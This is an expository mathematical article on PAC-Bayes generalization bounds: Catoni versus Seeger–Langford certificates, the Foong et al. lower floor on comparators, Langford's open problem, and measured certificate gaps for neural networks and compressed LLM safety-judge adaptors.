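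Catoni uses an infinite grid, so the user doesn't have to guess a range. The values of nβ are the powers of some fixed ratio above 1, and the kth power, counting from zero, gets a share of δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)). These shares add up to δ. The grid omits values of nβ below 1, which would give a bound above 1 anyway for any δ up to about 0.37. With a ratio of 2, the best grid point in the running example is nβ = 512, which has k = 9 and adds log 110, or 4.70 nats. The certificate is 0.189, compared with 0.176 before. The extra nats alone would raise it to 0.185, and the rest of the increase occurs because the grid doesn't contain the best β.

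The other valid route starts from the Seeger–Langford bound. By Lemma E.1, C_β is never larger than kl, so on every sample for which that bound holds, C_β(r(Q), R(Q)) has the same upper limit for all β at once. This requires no further probability argument. Rearranging gives

R(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−β·r(Q) − (KL(Q||P) + log(2√n/δ))/n)] / (1 − e^(−β))

for every β above 0 and every Q simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. This is Theorem 6 of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, who observe that the earlier papers contained the idea but never stated it as a PAC-Bayes bound. Their proof writes kl as a maximum over two free numbers, of which only the difference matters, and that difference is β.

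The user can now pick β after seeing the data, but minimizing over β gives the Seeger–Langford bound again, 0.184 at β = 0.707. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues call the theorem a strengthened version of Catoni's bound, and it is stronger in that it holds for all β at once. For a β fixed before seeing the data, it is weaker than the original, giving 0.189 instead of 0.183 at β = 1.

| Choice of β | Nats added | Certificate |
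|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 0 | 0.183 |
| Best of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 | 1.61 | 0.183 |
| Best with nβ = 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 4.70 | 0.189 |
| Best with nβ = 1, 2, 3, …, n | 6.91 | 0.189 |
| Best of all β above 0 | 4.15 | 0.184 |

Covering every β adds a smaller term here than covering Catoni's grid. For large samples, the grid adds the smaller term, because log(2√n) grows like half of log n, while the extra term for a grid of powers grows only like log log n. With a million examples, log(2√n) is 7.60, and the grid point at β = 0.52 adds 6.04. Alquier makes the same comparison for the older square-root bounds and warns that the constants can favour a bound without a parameter when the sample is small.

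Lemma E.1 also shows that the log(2√n) term comes, in this proof, from letting β depend on the data. For each possible outcome k, exp(n·kl(k/n, p)) is the largest value of exp(n·C_β(k/n, p)) over β, so averaging it over samples means using the best β for each sample. The average is 1 when β is fixed, but it rises to I_kl(n), or about 40 at n = 1,000, when β is chosen separately for each sample.

### Is it worth guessing β?

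In the running example, even a perfect guess of β would lower the certificate by only 0.008 compared with the Seeger–Langford bound. The advantage is smaller still at β = 1, and it disappears if we replace 2√n with the exact constant, since both bounds are then 0.1831.

A bad guess can loosen the certificate far more. Suppose a user expects a training error of 2% and a divergence of 20 nats. Catoni's approximation then gives β = 1.53, but if the training error turns out to be 10%, the certificate is 0.206. The divergence is often harder to predict than the training error. If the user fixes β = 1 and the divergence turns out to be 2,000 nats instead of 20, the Catoni formula gives 1.39, which is vacuous, while the Seeger–Langford bound is 0.924. With the best β, 4.7, the Catoni certificate would have been only 0.0004 lower than the Seeger–Langford bound, because the latter's extra 4.15 nats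 are small compared with 2,000.

A short grid avoids most of this risk. With the five values from 0.25 to 4, the bound is 0.927 in the case with 2,000 nats, slightly above Seeger–Langford, and in the original example it is slightly below. If a user has a rough idea of the right β, the grid seems a better choice than a single guess; otherwise, the Seeger–Langford bound is safer.

Germain and colleagues trained linear classifiers by minimising the Catoni objective, and chose β by ten-fold cross-validation on the training data. A Catoni certificate for that β would have been invalid because β depended on the data, so they computed the certificate from the Seeger–Langford bound, which holds for every posterior, however the learner found it. In their experiments, this method generally produced much more accurate classifiers than minimising the Seeger–Langford bound with the same prior.

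The uniform version also allows training and certification with the same formula. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues suggest alternating between finding the best posterior for the current β and finding the best β for the current posterior. The first step has the same explicit solution as for a fixed β. The second step needs no search, because Lemma E.2 gives the best β for a fixed posterior by inverting kl and putting the result into the formula for β. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues describe this search as tedious because the bound is not convex in β, but the bound has only one minimum in β because C_β is concave in β. Neither step can raise the bound, though the procedure may stop at a pair that is not the best overall.

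### Zero training error

If the posterior makes no training errors (q = 0), no finite β is best. The comparator is then −log(1 − p + p·e^(−β)), which rises towards −log(1 − p) = kl(0, p) as β grows but never reaches it. Germain and colleagues call this limit a maximum in their proposition, and Foong and colleagues correct this in Lemma E.2.

Lemma E.4 shows that the bounds also converge to the bound given by the limiting comparator. For q = 0, the Catoni bound is the smaller of 1 and (1 − e^(−α))/(1 − e^(−β)). As β grows, the denominator tends to 1 and the bound falls to 1 − e^(−α). Solving −log(1 − p) ≤ α, where the left side is the limiting comparator, gives the same bound on p.

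In this case the limit is a valid certificate. Catoni proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior with zero empirical risk satisfies

R(Q) ≤ 1 − exp(−[KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ)]/n)

The bound has no extra term for a grid of β values and no logarithm of n, because it decreases as β grows. If it fails on a sample for one β, it also fails on that sample for every larger β. The sets of bad samples are therefore nested, as they are for a single hypothesis, and since each has probability at most δ, so does their union. With the running example's other inputs unchanged, the certificate is 0.0227, compared with 0.0268 from Seeger–Langford.

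A user who plans to apply this formula when there are no training errors, and another bound when there are, has to split δ between the two. An equal split adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, and raises the certificate to 0.0234.

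## What is the tightest bound this kind of proof can give?

The general theorem accepts any convex comparator, but Foong and colleagues proved that none can give a lower certificate than the best Catoni bound for the data in hand. That bound equals the conjectured kl bound from the previous section, which is the Seeger–Langford bound without its log(2√n) term.

### Why no comparator goes below the floor

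Write q for the empirical Gibbs risk and α for [KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ)]/n, as before. The certificate from a comparator Δ is the largest p for which

Δ(q, p) ≤ α + log(I_Δ(n))/n

A steeper comparator lets Δ(q, p) pass the right-hand side at a smaller p, which tightens the bound, but it also increases the constant I_Δ(n), which loosens it. Doubling kl, for example, makes the constant infinite and the bound vacuous. For a single success in n flips, exp(2n·kl(1/n, p)) grows like 1/p² as p shrinks, while the probability of that outcome shrinks only like p, so the mean of the exponential has no upper limit. Theorem 4 of Foong and colleagues shows that no choice of Δ gives a tighter bound than kl would if its constant were 1.

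Their proof uses convex conjugates. A convex function (with a mild continuity condition) is the upper envelope of all the planes that lie below it, so

Δ(q, p) = sup over a, b of [a·q + b·p − Δ*(a, b)]

Here a and b are the slopes of a plane, and the conjugate Δ*(a, b) is how far one has to lower the plane to fit it under Δ.

The proof begins with a lower bound on I_Δ(n). Since Δ lies above each of its planes, exp(nΔ(k/n, r)) is at least exp(ak + nbr − nΔ*(a, b)). The mean of e^(ak) over n flips of a coin with success probability r is (1 − r + r·e^a)^n. Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives

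log(I_Δ(n))/n ≥ b·r + log(1 − r + r·e^a) − Δ*(a, b)

for all a, b and r. Let A be the supremum of the right-hand side, so that log(I_Δ(n))/n is at least A.

The same inequality limits Δ from above. Setting r = p and rearranging shows that −Δ*(a, b) is at most A − b·p − log(1 − p + p·e^a). When we put this into the formula for Δ, the terms in b cancel:

Δ(q, p) ≤ A + sup over a of [a·q − log(1 − p + p·e^a)]

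Setting a = −β turns the bracket into the Catoni comparator C_β(q, p). Its largest value over all β is kl(q, p) by Lemma E.1, so Δ(q, p) ≤ kl(q, p) + A.

Now let p* be the conjectured kl bound, for which kl(q, p*) = α. Then

Δ(q, p*) ≤ α + A ≤ α + log(I_Δ(n))/n

so the bound from Δ still allows a population risk of p*, and its certificate can't be lower. As the previous section showed, the best Catoni bound reaches p*, or approaches it if q is 0.

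Change of measure gives a shorter route to the same inequality. Apply it to two sequences of n coin flips, one with success probability q and the other with p, whose divergence is n·kl(q, p). Take φ(k) = nΔ(k/n, p). By Jensen's inequality, the mean of φ under the first coin is at least nΔ(q, p), and the mean of exp(φ) under the second is at most I_Δ(n). Together these give

n·Δ(q, p) ≤ n·kl(q, p) + log I_Δ(n)

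In this version, a comparator reaches the floor only if change of measure is exact, which requires that reweighting the flips of coin p by exp(nΔ(k/n, p)) turns them into flips of coin q. That happens only if Δ(k/n, p) is linear in k, with the slope of the best Catoni comparator. So Δ must be linear in the empirical risk at the population risk p*, but it need not be linear at other population risks.

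Theorem 4 also covers bounds that replace n by 0.9n in the exponent, because 0.9·kl is itself a comparator. Adding a constant c to Δ leaves the bound unchanged, since it also multiplies I_Δ(n) by e^(nc) and the two changes cancel.

### What the floor means for random data

The best Catoni parameter β depends on the sample, but a user has to fix Δ before seeing the sample. By Corollary 3, the average certificate from a Δ fixed in advance is at least the average of the conjectured kl bound, for any data distribution, prior and learning algorithm. This follows from Theorem 4, which holds on every sample. The two averages can be equal, for instance if the data never vary, because the same β is then always best.

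The conjectured bound is not a certificate, but the corollary lets a user compare it with a valid bound to see how much a better comparator could lower the certificate at most. In the running example, the Seeger–Langford certificate is 0.184 and the conjectured bound is 0.176, so a better comparator could lower the certificate by at most 0.008. A much larger reduction requires changing something else. Halving the divergence from 20 to 10 nats, for example with a better prior, would lower the certificate to 0.164.

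The floor does not depend on the population risk, which appears in Theorem 4 and Corollary 3 only as the quantity to be bounded. In the running example, the floor would be 0.176 whether the predictor errs on 11% or 17% of new examples. A certificate equal to the floor can therefore still be far above the population risk, even though it is the best this theorem can give for that training error and divergence.

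### Is one Catoni bound good enough on average?

Foong and colleagues argue that it is not, and they work out an example by hand. In the example, the empirical Gibbs risk is always 1/2, and the divergence is 1 nat or 100 nats with equal probability. Their appendix does not restate n and δ, but the printed Catoni values match n = 30 and δ = 0.1, the settings they use in their other checks.

When q = 1/2, kl inversion gives ½(1 + √(1 − e^(−2y))) as the largest p for which kl(1/2, p) is at most y. Let u be the average of e^(−α), which is 0.464 here. The smallest value of the average Catoni bound over β is then ½(1 + √(1 − u²)), or 0.943, at β = 2.803.

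For the Seeger–Langford bound, the paper prints an average of 0.836 and concludes that it beats the Catoni bound by more than 10%. The 0.836 can't be right, because the conjectured kl bound averages 0.861 and Corollary 3 rules out anything lower. Putting the exact constant I_kl(30) ≈ 7.5 into the paper's own formula gives 0.887. The printed expression for the constant has an inverted fraction, which may or may not be the cause of the error. The Seeger–Langford bound is still tighter than the Catoni bound, which averages 0.943, but the difference is 0.056, about half the printed margin.

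Another problem with the comparison is that, at β = 2.803, the Catoni formula gives 1.056 when the divergence is 100 nats. No risk exceeds 1, and the paper's definition of a certificate only allows values up to 1. Once we cap the formula at 1, a user would choose the β that is best for 1 nat and accept a vacuous bound for 100 nats.

| Bound | 1 nat | 100 nats | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjectured kl | 0.722 | 0.9997 | 0.861 |
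| Seeger–Langford, exact constant | 0.773 | 0.9998 | 0.887 |
| Catoni, β = 2.803, no cap | 0.830 | 1.056 | 0.943 |
| Catoni, β = 0.956, capped at 1 | 0.722 | 1 | 0.861 |

The ranking therefore holds after the arithmetical correction but not with the cap, which brings a Catoni bound with fixed β within 0.0002 of the floor. Another counterexample in the paper has the same weakness. Its data give an empirical risk of 30% with 1 nat or 40% with 50 nats, again with equal probability. At the reported best β of 2.32, the Catoni formula gives 1.032 for the second pair. With the cap, the Catoni bound at the best fixed β averages 0.766, compared with 0.789 for Seeger–Langford.

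The conclusion is still correct, as a less extreme example shows. Suppose the running example has 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and an empirical risk of 0.10, but the divergence is 20 or 500 nats with equal probability. The best β is 0.655 in the first case and about 2.5 in the second. The best single β for both cases, 1.82, gives certificates of 0.221 and 0.592, which are both well below 1 and average 0.406. Seeger–Langford averages 0.381 and the conjectured bound 0.376. So when the divergence varies a lot between samples, fixing β can loosen Catoni's bound far more than the log(2√n) term loosens Seeger–Langford.

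### Searching for better comparators by computer

Foong and colleagues also tested their results numerically by training a neural network as the comparator. The network had one hidden layer of softplus units (a smooth version of the function that replaces negative values with zero) and positive output weights, so the comparator was convex. They trained it to minimise the certificate with n = 30 and δ = 0.1. They approximated the supremum in I_Δ(n) on a grid with spacing 0.00001 and inverted the comparator on a grid with spacing 0.0001.

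They began with fixed inputs. For an empirical risk of 2% and a divergence of 1 nat, the best Catoni bound is 0.161, while Seeger–Langford gives 0.221 with the exact constant. For 5% and 2 nats, the values are 0.249 and 0.308. In both cases the learned bound approached the Catoni value from above, as Theorem 4 requires. Some of the learned functions looked quite unlike the best Catoni comparator but gave almost the same certificates, because a comparator only has to match Catoni's at one population risk.

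They then let the inputs vary. When the two pairs above were equally likely, the network again came close to the floor of 0.2050, but there was little room for improvement because a single Catoni bound with β = 1.99 already averages 0.2055. With the pairs (30%, 1 nat) and (40%, 50 nats), the learned comparator did better than Seeger–Langford and again seemed to approach the floor. Foong and colleagues took these runs as initial evidence that some comparator might reach the floor.

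The results for harder mixtures were less clear. Two of these mixtures contained three pairs each, and the researchers ran each only once, for roughly 25 hours. The bound fluctuated between about the 10,000th and the millionth step. The researchers suggest that the network may have been too small, the learning rate too high or the approximations too coarse. They also say that there may be no comparator that reaches the floor for these data.

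Even the smooth runs are weak evidence on that question. A curve that gets numerically close to the floor looks the same whether or not it could ever reach it, and the runs use only two possible outcomes, far fewer than a real learning problem produces.

### Langford's problem

Whether the logarithmic term can be removed is an old question. Foong and colleagues trace it to Problem 6.1.2 in Langford's 2002 thesis and write that Langford conjectured that it can. The reason for thinking so is that the Occam bound, which Langford proves for a single hypothesis, has no logarithm of n.

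Suppose the predictor in the running example is a single hypothesis with prior probability e^(−20). The Occam bound then certifies a risk of at most 0.176, exactly the conjectured value, while Seeger–Langford gives 0.184. Langford (2005) proves that nobody can improve the Occam bound without extra information.

The Occam bound is much looser when the posterior is spread out. If Q is uniform over m hypotheses with equal prior probability, the divergence is log(1/P(h)) − log m. The Occam bound uses log(1/P(h)) for each hypothesis, which is log m more than the divergence, while Seeger–Langford uses the divergence plus log(2√n). At n = 1,000 the two bounds are equal when m is about 63, and Seeger–Langford is lower for larger m. With a continuous prior, the Occam bound is vacuous because each hypothesis has prior probability zero. Langford's problem is in effect whether one bound can have both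 the Occam bound's low constant for a single hypothesis and Seeger–Langford's smaller complexity term when the posterior is spread out.

### Can a single comparator remove the term?

Foong and colleagues turned this into their Open Problem 1. They ask whether, for an arbitrary distribution over data sets, there is a Δ whose average certificate equals the average of the conjectured kl bound, and if not, how close one can get.

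A yes would settle Langford's problem, even if nobody had found the comparator Δ itself. The certificate from Δ is at least as high as the conjectured bound on every sample, so if their averages are equal, the two agree on almost every sample. The conjectured bound would then have the same guarantee as the certificate.

But the condition for reaching the floor shows that, in general, the answer to the first question is no. Suppose that n = 30, δ = 0.1, and a learning algorithm ends up with one of two results, each half the time:

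| Empirical risk | Divergence | Conjectured kl bound | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8.74 nats | 0.50 | 2.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.17 nats | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Every comparator gives a certificate above 0.50 in at least one of the two cases, because Δ(q, 0.5) must be a straight line in q with slope −2.20 to reach the floor in the first case and slope −0.85 to reach it in the second. A sequence of comparators also can't come arbitrarily close to the floor in both cases, because the reweighted coin flips would have to resemble flips with success probability 0.10 and flips with success probability 0.30 at the same time.

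One of the two runs in which the optimiser struggled resembles this example. Two of its three pairs have similar conjectured bounds (0.405 and 0.451) but different best values of β (2.06 and 1.31).

This rules out one way of proving the conjectured kl bound, and so supports Maurer's earlier judgement that a proof would have to take a completely different path. The bound could still be valid even though no comparator reproduces it.

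The second question, how close one can get, has a partial answer. Choose several values of β in advance, give them weights w that add up to 1, and define

Δ(q, p) = (1/n)·log Σ w_β·exp(n·C_β(q, p))

This function is convex, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of convex functions is convex. Its constant is exactly 1, because each term has a mean of 1. It is therefore a legitimate comparator and gives a valid certificate with no log n term. If the learning algorithm can produce only m different pairs of empirical risk and divergence, equal weights on their m best values of β come within log m nats of the floor.

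In the two-case example, this mixture averages 0.521, compared with 0.526 for the best single Catoni bound, 0.555 for Seeger–Langford, and a floor of 0.50. The mixture is never worse than dividing δ over the same grid of values, but the improvement can be tiny. For the five-value grid in the previous section, it lowers the certificate from 0.1827 to 0.1824. Real learning algorithms can produce so many different pairs that log m would be useless, so it is still unclear how close a comparator can get in general.

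### The best comparator for other losses

Theorem 4 requires the loss to lie between 0 and 1 so that the proof can replace losses by coin flips. Hellström and Guedj removed this restriction and thereby explained why kl appears. They assume that the loss X fluctuates no more than some known family of distributions, in the sense that the logarithm of the mean of e^(tX) is at most the value for a member of the family with the same mean. The best comparator is then the convex conjugate of that family member's logarithm. This conjugate is called the Cramér function, and it measures how quickly the chance of an unusual average shrinks as the number of observations grows.

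For coin flips the Cramér function is kl(q, p). For a Gaussian with known variance σ² it is (q − p)²/(2σ²), and for a Poisson distribution it is p − q + q·log(q/p). A loss between 0 and 1 also satisfies the Gaussian condition with σ = 1/2, which gives the comparator 2(q − p)² and the square-root bound. The square-root bound is weaker than the kl bound because the Gaussian family describes such losses less closely than coin flips do.

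For bounds on averages over all samples, which need no logarithm of n, Hellström and Guedj prove that the Cramér function is the best comparator and that the resulting bound is valid. The same argument works if another measure of complexity replaces the divergence in the general bound. For a guarantee on individual samples, they find the same gap as Foong and colleagues between the floor, which has a constant of 1, and the valid bound, which has a larger constant. For Poisson losses the larger constant is infinite, so putting the Cramér function directly into the general theorem gives no bound. They obtain a finite bound by combining Catoni-type bounds.

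This combination also helps with ordinary error rates if the user knows in advance that either the divergence or the expected number of training errors, n·r(Q), cannot exceed some limit u. Hellström and Guedj then replace 2√n with 2e times u, with u rounded up to a whole number. For u = 5, the new constant is 27.2 at every sample size. Its logarithm is 3.30, compared with 7.60 for log(2√n) at a million examples. At n = 1,000, however, the replacement helps only up to u = 11, so it does not help in the running example, which has a divergence of 20 nats and 100 errors.

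Some bounds are not subject to the floor because they do not come from the general theorem. One example is the exact binomial calculation for a predictor chosen without the test data. With 1 mistake on 30 held-out examples and δ = 0.1, it gives 0.124, whereas the conjectured kl bound with zero divergence gives 0.153. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* provides another example. Besides replacing the divergence, it controls the gap between the risks through the winnings of an algorithm that bets on the losses, so the bound can be tighter when the variance is small.

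The conjectured kl bound was still unproved when Hellström and Guedj revised their paper in 2024. They report that Casado and colleagues had shown that the extra term is at most logarithmic in n for general losses, provided that n − 1 replaces n in the denominator. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (October 2025) still derives its kl bound through Jensen's inequality, change of measure and Markov's inequality, and still has 2√n inside the logarithm.

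## How close do the computed bounds come to measured error on neural networks?

The gap between a certificate and a network's error depends on the network's training error and divergence, which researchers have to compute case by case. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first certificates below 1 for networks with more weights than training examples. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, then trained the prior on part of the data and reported certificates within a few points of the test error. Zhou and colleagues (2019) and Lotfi and colleagues (2022 and 2024) instead compressed trained networks and used the length of the compressed file as the complexity term. Lamb and colleagues have since applied this idea to language models that judge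 whether text is safe. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, estimate the divergence from training errors alone, but their numbers are not guarantees.

The image tasks in the table are MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The "binary" versions merge the ten classes into two.

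| Source | Network and task | n | Prior | Failure probability | Certificate | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | 1 hidden layer of 600 units, binary MNIST | 55,000 | Gaussian around random initial weights | 0.035 | 0.161 | 0.034 | 0.127 |
| Dziugaite and Roy | 2 hidden layers of 1,200 units, binary MNIST | 55,000 | same | 0.035 | 0.223 | 0.035 | 0.188 |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Fully connected, MNIST | 60,000 | Gaussian around random initial weights | 0.035 | 0.316 | 0.092 | 0.223 |
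| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Convolutional, MNIST | 60,000 | same | 0.035 | 0.217 | 0.051 | 0.165 |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Convolutional, MNIST | 30,000 | trained on the other 30,000 | 0.035 | 0.0155 | 0.0104 | 0.0051 |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Convolutional, 15 layers, CIFAR-10 | 15,000 | trained on the other 35,000 | 0.035 | 0.181 | 0.146 | 0.034 |
| Lamb and colleagues | Five safety judges, Egida | 792 | description length | 0.05 | 0.360–0.395 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.188–0.239 |
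| Lamb and colleagues | same, OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | same | 0.05 | 0.258–0.305 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.100–0.149 |
| Lamb and colleagues | same, Aegis | 28,984 | same | 0.05 | 0.178–0.322 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.009–0.088 |
| Lamb and colleagues | same, BeaverTails | 300,567 | same | 0.05 | 0.169–0.226 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.006–0.018 |
| Maurer and colleagues | Fully connected, MNIST | 60,000 | Gaussian around zero | 0.01 | (0.247) | 0.034 | 0.213 |
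| Maurer and colleagues | Convolutional, MNIST | 60,000 | same | 0.01 | (0.203) | 0.018 | 0.184 |
| Maurer and colleagues | LeNet-5, binary MNIST | 8,000 | same | 0.01 | (0.0375) | 0.0317 | 0.0058 |
| Maurer and colleagues | VGG-16, binary CIFAR-10 | 8,000 | same | 0.01 | (0.203) | 0.090 | 0.113 |

Here n counts only the examples that enter the bound. The rows for the safety judges give the range over five models, and the gap is the range of the five differences. Parentheses mark numbers that depend on an unproved assumption.

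### From two hidden units to millions of weights

Langford and Rich Caruana had already computed a PAC-Bayes bound in 2001 for a neural network with only two hidden units and a few hundred training examples. After training, they measured how far each weight could move before the training error rose by about one percentage point, and used those distances as the widths of a Gaussian posterior. If a weight can move far without raising the error much, its posterior can be wide, which keeps the divergence from a wide prior small.

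Dziugaite and Roy explain that this method fails for large networks because a single weight often has no noticeable effect on the error, so its individual tolerance is a poor guide to how much noise all the weights can take together. They started from a network trained in the usual way and used gradient descent to minimize a relaxed form of the bound, adjusting the means and variances of all the weights at once. They also centred the prior on the random initial weights instead of zero, so the divergence depends on how far training moved the weights rather than on their size. They chose the prior's variance from a grid and accounted for the choice with a union bound, as one can for Catoni's β.

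The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The network with one hidden layer of 600 units has 471,000 weights, and the KL divergence between its posterior and the prior was 5,144 nats. The training error of a predictor with random weights is an average over infinitely many networks, so it can't be computed exactly. Dziugaite and Roy therefore drew 150,000 networks from the posterior and used them to compute an upper limit on the average that fails with probability at most 1%. The PAC-Bayes bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, which brings the total failure probability to at most the 3.5% in the table.

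The certificate of 0.161 is almost five times the test error of 0.034. The logarithm of n contributes only about 0.0002 to the certificate, so even a proof of the conjectured kl bound would leave this gap almost unchanged.

The certificates distinguish learning from memorising. A network of nearly the same size trained on random labels still reached a training error below 1%, but its posterior was 201,131 nats from the prior and the bound was above 1. The certificates were less useful for comparing networks trained on the true labels. They rose from 0.161 to 0.223 as the networks grew to 2.4 million weights, while the test errors of the randomised networks stayed between 0.032 and 0.035.

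In a 2018 follow-up, Dziugaite and Roy learned the prior from the same data they used for the bound, and corrected for the reuse with a method from differential privacy. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues list the 2018 results for MNIST as a bound of 21% for a predictor with a test error of 12%, and a bound of 65% for one with a test error of 6%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used the same architecture and reported a bound of 2.8% for a predictor with a test error of 2.0%.

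### Priors trained on part of the data

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained this improvement by training an ordinary network on half of the training set and centring the prior on its trained weights. They then trained the posterior on the whole training set but computed the bound only on the half not used for the prior, so the bound needs no correction for reusing data.

They also changed the training objective. Dziugaite and Roy had minimised a square-root bound, which follows from kl(q, p) ≥ 2(p − q)² and is loose at low error rates. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues instead used

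kl(q, p) ≥ (p − q)² / (2p) for p above q

which is the better estimate whenever p is below 1/4. Both teams used these relaxations only for training, and computed the final certificates by kl inversion.

The new objective alone still left a gap between the certificate and the test error. With a prior centred on random weights, the convolutional network's certificate on MNIST was 0.217, against a test error of 0.051. With the trained prior, the certificate fell to 0.0155 and the test error to 0.0104. On CIFAR-10, using 70% of the data for the prior gave a certificate of 0.181 and a test error of 0.146. *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019), which this work builds on, had mentioned initial CIFAR-10 certificates three times the test error.

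Training the posterior barely reduces test error in these tight cases. On MNIST, the network at the centre of the trained prior had a test error of 0.0104, the same as the final random predictor. On CIFAR-10, training the posterior lowered the error from 0.149 to 0.146. The certificates mostly describe a network trained on half or 70% of the examples and checked on the rest. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* similarly says that on tasks like CIFAR-10 the approach becomes equivalent to a train–test split with added complexity.

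The printed certificates for trained priors also seem too low. With the printed training error and divergence, the Seeger–Langford formula gives 0.0162 for MNIST at n = 30,000, instead of the printed 0.0155, and 0.1825 for CIFAR-10 at n = 15,000, instead of 0.1806. Both printed values fit, to within rounding, if n is the size of the full training set (60,000 for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10). The paper prints the divergence divided by n, so if that n is also the full training set, the actual divergence is larger than the one used in this calculation. The correct certificates would then be about 0.017 and 0.206, and the CIFAR-10 gap would be 0.060 instead of 0.034. The certificates for random priors do not have this problem, because they use the whole training set.

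### A prior from the length of a file

Compression gives a small divergence without setting aside data for the prior. Before seeing the data, the user fixes a decoder that turns strings of bits into models. No valid string may be the beginning of another. Under this condition, giving each model a prior probability of 2^(−L), where L is the length of its string in bits, produces probabilities that add up to at most 1. If the posterior puts all its weight on one model, then

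KL(Q||P) ≤ L × log 2

so every bit costs 0.69 nats. The string doesn't have to be the shortest possible description of the model. A wasteful code gives a looser certificate, but still a valid one.

Zhou and colleagues pruned trained networks and used the pruned networks' description lengths in a version of Catoni's bound. Lotfi and colleagues improved the compression for image classifiers in "PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization" (2022). They extended the method to language models in two 2024 papers. One restricts training to a random subspace of a small add-on to the model, and the other uses structured weight matrices and rounds the weights more coarsely after training.

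The earlier language-model certificates concern how well a model predicts the next token, the word or word fragment that follows a text. Lamb and colleagues certify how often a model misjudges the safety of a text, so their numbers do not replace the earlier ones. They improve the method by compressing with Brotli, which produced files 5–17% shorter than the usual gzip, and by using a better code for the file's length, which saved another 4 to 12 bits. They also use the version of the Catoni bound that holds for all β at once instead of the one with a fixed β.

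### Certificates for safety judges

The judges come from two families of existing safety models, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, and have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Lamb and colleagues froze these parameters and trained a small adaptor, a set of extra numbers that modifies the model's weights. The frozen model doesn't depend on the data used in the bound, so the decoder can include it. Only the adaptor, and anything else needed to reconstruct it, adds to the description length.

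The usual adaptor, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds a product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. Even after rounding and compression, its files took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on BeaverTails. At 0.69 nats per bit, the smallest file is more than half a million nats, compared with about 300,000 examples. The certificate was 1.000 for every model on every benchmark.

The new adaptor LoRA-GT can have as few as one trainable number per layer, which fixed random matrices spread over all the layer's weight matrices. In the Llama Guard model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, these numbers take 64 bits when each is rounded to 2 bits. An earlier version stored a 16-bit scale for each layer, adding 512 bits. LoRA-GT uses one scale for the whole model, so the total falls from 576 bits to 80. Encoding the file's length brings this to 91 bits, or 63 nats, and a few more bits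 record the random seed and the choice of settings.

All certificates hold with probability at least 95%. On BeaverTails, the largest benchmark, they are 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points above the test error. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard judge has a certificate of 0.169 and a test error of 0.162. On Egida, a collection of attempts to make models misbehave, the gaps are 19 to 24 points. The certificates there are still below the 50% error rate of random guessing, but they can be more than twice the measured error.

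The test errors are estimates. Egida's test set has only 196 examples, so a measured error of 0.158 has a 95% margin of about ±0.05, but a gap of 0.20 is clearly too large to be sampling error. The smallest gap on Aegis is 0.009, which is within the margin of 0.017 from its 1,925 test examples. BeaverTails has 33,396 test examples and a margin of about 0.004, so its gaps are small but probably not zero.

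Lamb and colleagues also certify the Brier loss, the squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the correct label (0 or 1). A judge that always answers "50%" has a Brier loss of 0.25. On Egida the certificates range from 0.307 to 0.337, so they don't prove that the judge's probabilities are better than this constant answer, although the test losses of 0.118 to 0.141 suggest that they are. On BeaverTails the certificates range from 0.129 to 0.160, well below 0.25.

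Since each certificate covers a single compressed model, the Occam bound would apply with the same prior and without the term in n. In Lamb and colleagues' version, that term is log(2 + √(2n)), which is 3.7 nats on Egida and 6.7 nats on BeaverTails. With the test error used in place of the training error, dropping the term would lower the best Egida certificate from 0.360 to about 0.355. On BeaverTails the improvement would be less than 0.001. There is little reason not to make this change, but it would remove only a few percent of the Egida gap.

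### How much accuracy a tighter certificate costs

Simplifying a model can tighten its certificate, but the simpler model may make more mistakes. Lamb and colleagues describe this loss of accuracy as generally slight. The table compares their LoRA-GT judges with ordinary LoRA judges.

| Benchmark | Test error, LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Increase per model, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 0.087–0.112 | 0.143–0.204 | 3.1–9.2 |
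| OpenAI Moderation | 0.080–0.116 | 0.134–0.202 | 3.6–9.2 |
| Aegis | 0.106–0.118 | 0.139–0.282 | 2.8–16.4 |
| BeaverTails | 0.140–0.146 | 0.162–0.213 | 2.1–6.7 |

"Slight" seems to understate the loss of accuracy. On Aegis, the error of the smaller Llama Guard model more than doubled, from 11.8% to 28.2%. The comparison favours LoRA somewhat, because the paper shows the LoRA setting with the lowest test error and the LoRA-GT setting with the lowest certificate. But even on BeaverTails, where accuracy falls least, the drop for every model is larger than the remaining gap between certificate and test error.

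Most of this loss comes from the small number of trainable parameters and was present before rounding. Rounding raised the training error by an average of 6.5 points at two bits per number and 0.4 points at four bits. Whether the shorter two-bit file makes up for the extra errors depends on n, because at the best β, an increase in training error raises the bound as much as lengthening the file by nβ times that increase, in nats.

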